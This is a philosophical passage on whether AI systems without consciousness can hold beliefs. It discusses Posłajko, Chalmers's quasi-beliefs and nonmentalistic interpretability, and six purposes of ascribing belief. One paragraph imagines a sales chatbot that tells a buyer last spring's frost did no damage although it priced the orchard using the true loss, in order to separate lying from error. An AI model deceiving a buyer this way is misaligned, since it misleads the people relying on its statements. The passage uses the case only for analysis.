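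Even if beliefs have no hidden essence, Posłajko thinks that behaving like a believer is not enough to be one. He imagines a robot, roughly a chatbot combined with a robotic vacuum cleaner, that answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers, and uses them to pursue aims that someone else has set. He doubts that it is a true believer, because it has no motives or plans of its own. This standard excludes the frost controller without relying on consciousness, but it is unclear how independent a planner must be, since people also get many of their aims from their upbringing. Posłajko adds that we should ask whether calling robots believers would help with our social and moral aims.

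A more radical view is that beliefs exist only in models of agents. People and machines perceive and react, and a belief appears only when an observer models one of them as an agent to make sense of its behaviour. The observer can be the agent itself, if it models itself. This view doesn't support the argument, because the grower, like the controller, would have beliefs only in someone's model. The grower models herself and the controller doesn't, but a machine might be able to model itself without having any experience.

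The view also has trouble explaining mistakes about what people believe. If a neighbour says the grower thinks frost is coming when she doesn't, something about her must make his model wrong, most obviously that her behaviour doesn't fit it. But then the belief seems to be a real pattern in her behaviour, as Dennett held, which the model describes correctly or incorrectly. Posłajko raises a similar problem for interpretationism. He thinks interpretationists haven't made clear what they mean when they say that beliefs, unlike boulders, need interpretation. They could mean that interpretation helps to bring beliefs into existence, or just that beliefs are harder to identify than boulders.

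### Asking about attitudes without minds

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, takes a more practical approach. He wants to explain what AI systems do, and thinks this requires finding out their attitudes to propositions. If researchers find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The system's attitude to the proposition matters too. A lending system that represents members of some group being refused loans might have learned that this often happens, or might have it as a goal.

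To avoid disputes about whether such systems have minds, Chalmers proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which by definition don't require consciousness or a mind. He calls the study of them "nonmentalistic interpretability". On this approach, a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. By the same standard, the frost controller represents the chance of frost and aims to keep its costs down. Whether a system has genuine beliefs is a separate question. Chalmers thinks several notions are close to "belief", and he labels them belief1, belief2 and so on. Disputes about which one is really belief are then at least partly verbal, but people can still disagree substantively about which systems have each one.

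In the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that "quasi-belief" has the same definition that interpretationists give for belief, but that Chalmers stipulates this definition and does not offer it as a theory of belief. One can therefore say that Claude quasi-believes animal welfare is important without claiming that it has a human kind of belief. This helps when discussing other questions, but it leaves the original question open, since an interpretationist will say that quasi-beliefs are simply beliefs.

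### What people use ascriptions of belief for

Whether it matters that a system has only beliefs* or quasi-beliefs depends on people's purpose in saying that someone believes something. They have at least six, and not all of them require the same things.

An entity doesn't need consciousness or language for others to predict its actions from what it believes*. The nurse can predict where the robot will go this way, just as a dog's owner can predict that the dog will wait under the oak. The frost controller is so simple that its manual is more helpful than considering what it believes*, but that wouldn't be true of a machine that had learned its way around the orchard.

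Explaining errors is similar. Malcolm's dog barks up the wrong tree because it thinks the cat is there, and the robot opens the wrong drawer because it last left the pills there. Both explanations distinguish a mistake about the world from a fault in the system, so someone could correct the robot by telling it where the pills are rather than by repairing its wheels.

People can rely on testimony in two ways. They can treat a speaker's words as evidence, like the reading on a thermometer, or they can take her word for something, which makes her responsible if it is false. In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models can't have the intentions that meaning requires, but they accept that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs. If they are right, a model's words can be evidence without the model telling anyone anything.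 Functionalists can say that a non-conscious speaker with the right intentions could give its word, while premise 3 implies that it couldn't.

Criticising someone as unreasonable is harder to classify. The zombie doctor who prescribed penicillin despite a recorded allergy could follow her colleagues' criticism, answer it and improve. But Smithies holds that norms of justification don't apply to her states. Posłajko thinks that if people stopped treating beliefs as causes, they could still ascribe them when asking what reasons would justify an action, and it seems they could do this with the doctor. A dog that keeps barking up the oak after the cat has run past it is ignoring evidence, but nobody can point this out to the dog and expect an explanation. If the frost controller stops responding to its sensor, the grower can only have it repaired.

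A lie is usually a statement that the speaker takes to be false and makes in order to deceive. A dog can deceive its owner by limping for attention, but it can't lie. Suppose a chatbot selling an orchard tells a buyer that last spring's frost did no damage, although it calculated the price using the true figure, a loss of half the blossom. The buyer will want to know whether the chatbot had the wrong figure or had the right one and wrote something else. She can ask this without assuming that it has experiences, and the answer affects whether correcting its records would help. It is less clear whether she can blame the chatbot, though she may reasonably blame its owner.

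The last purpose is to understand what an experience is like for someone. If the grower's husband hears that she believes the crop is lost, he learns something about how she feels as well as what she will do. Someone who realises that a dog thinks its owner is at the door may understand its excitement. This purpose doesn't apply to a being that feels nothing, because it has no experience to understand.

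| Purpose | Without consciousness but with language | Without language but with consciousness | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting action | Yes | Yes | Yes, but of little use for very simple systems |
| Explaining error | Yes | Yes | Yes, but of little use for very simple systems |
| Relying on testimony | Yes as evidence; disputed as taking someone's word | No, though a bark can be evidence | No, though a reading can be evidence |
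| Criticising someone as unreasonable | Disputed | Only partly | No |
| Calling a false statement a lie | Yes for telling it from a mistake; disputed for blame | No | No |
| Understanding what an experience is like | No | Yes | No |

Consciousness is clearly necessary only for the last purpose. The three disputed entries all concern responsibility, and changing the definition of "belief" wouldn't resolve them. If the doctor's colleagues stopped using the word, they could still disagree about whether she deserved a reprimand or only needed retraining. They might also disagree about whether to punish her, which affects what they do. So their disagreement seems to be about ethics and what consciousness contributes to responsibility, not just about what "deserve" means.

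### One kind of state or two

A word with several uses can still name a single kind of thing, so the table doesn't show that "belief" is ambiguous. People use water for drinking, washing and putting out fires, and it is H₂O every time. In the grower, a single state seems to serve all six purposes. Her belief that frost is coming sends her to the heaters, makes her warning to the neighbours sincere, and makes her anxious. A functionalist can say that the robot has the same kind of state, which in people also leads to experiences.

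Posłajko's comparison of valves and predators suggests a way to test this. Both categories are defined by function, but valves have little else in common, while predators apparently share many other properties. If the states that guide action in people, dogs and non-conscious machines also shared properties that nobody had used to define them, this would be good evidence of a single kind that doesn't require consciousness. For example, each state might be harder to change the more other states depended on it.

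Posłajko sees little evidence of such regularities even among human beliefs. Moore and Botterill add that people store information in several formats, since a belief about what coffee smells like or what a friend looks like can contain much more than any sentence. Moore and Botterill still count these as beliefs, but the variety makes it less obvious that a single scientific category will cover them.

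Science may therefore need two words. In everyday speech, "weight" can mean both how much matter something contains and how strongly gravity pulls on it. A market trader can treat these as the same because they rise and fall together at her stall. Physicists need separate words, "mass" and "weight", because an astronaut on the Moon weighs about a sixth of what she did on Earth but has the same mass.

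In adult humans, a state that guides action usually comes with a disposition to feel convinced, so using one word for both causes little trouble. One exception is Peacocke's example of an academic whose votes conflict with her sincere opinion of foreign degrees. In a machine without experience, the state would always occur without the disposition. Psychologists might call the state "belief" and the disposition "conviction", or they might keep "belief" for states accompanied by the disposition and call the machine's state "belief*". They could describe the same facts either way, as long as they made clear which usage they had chosen.
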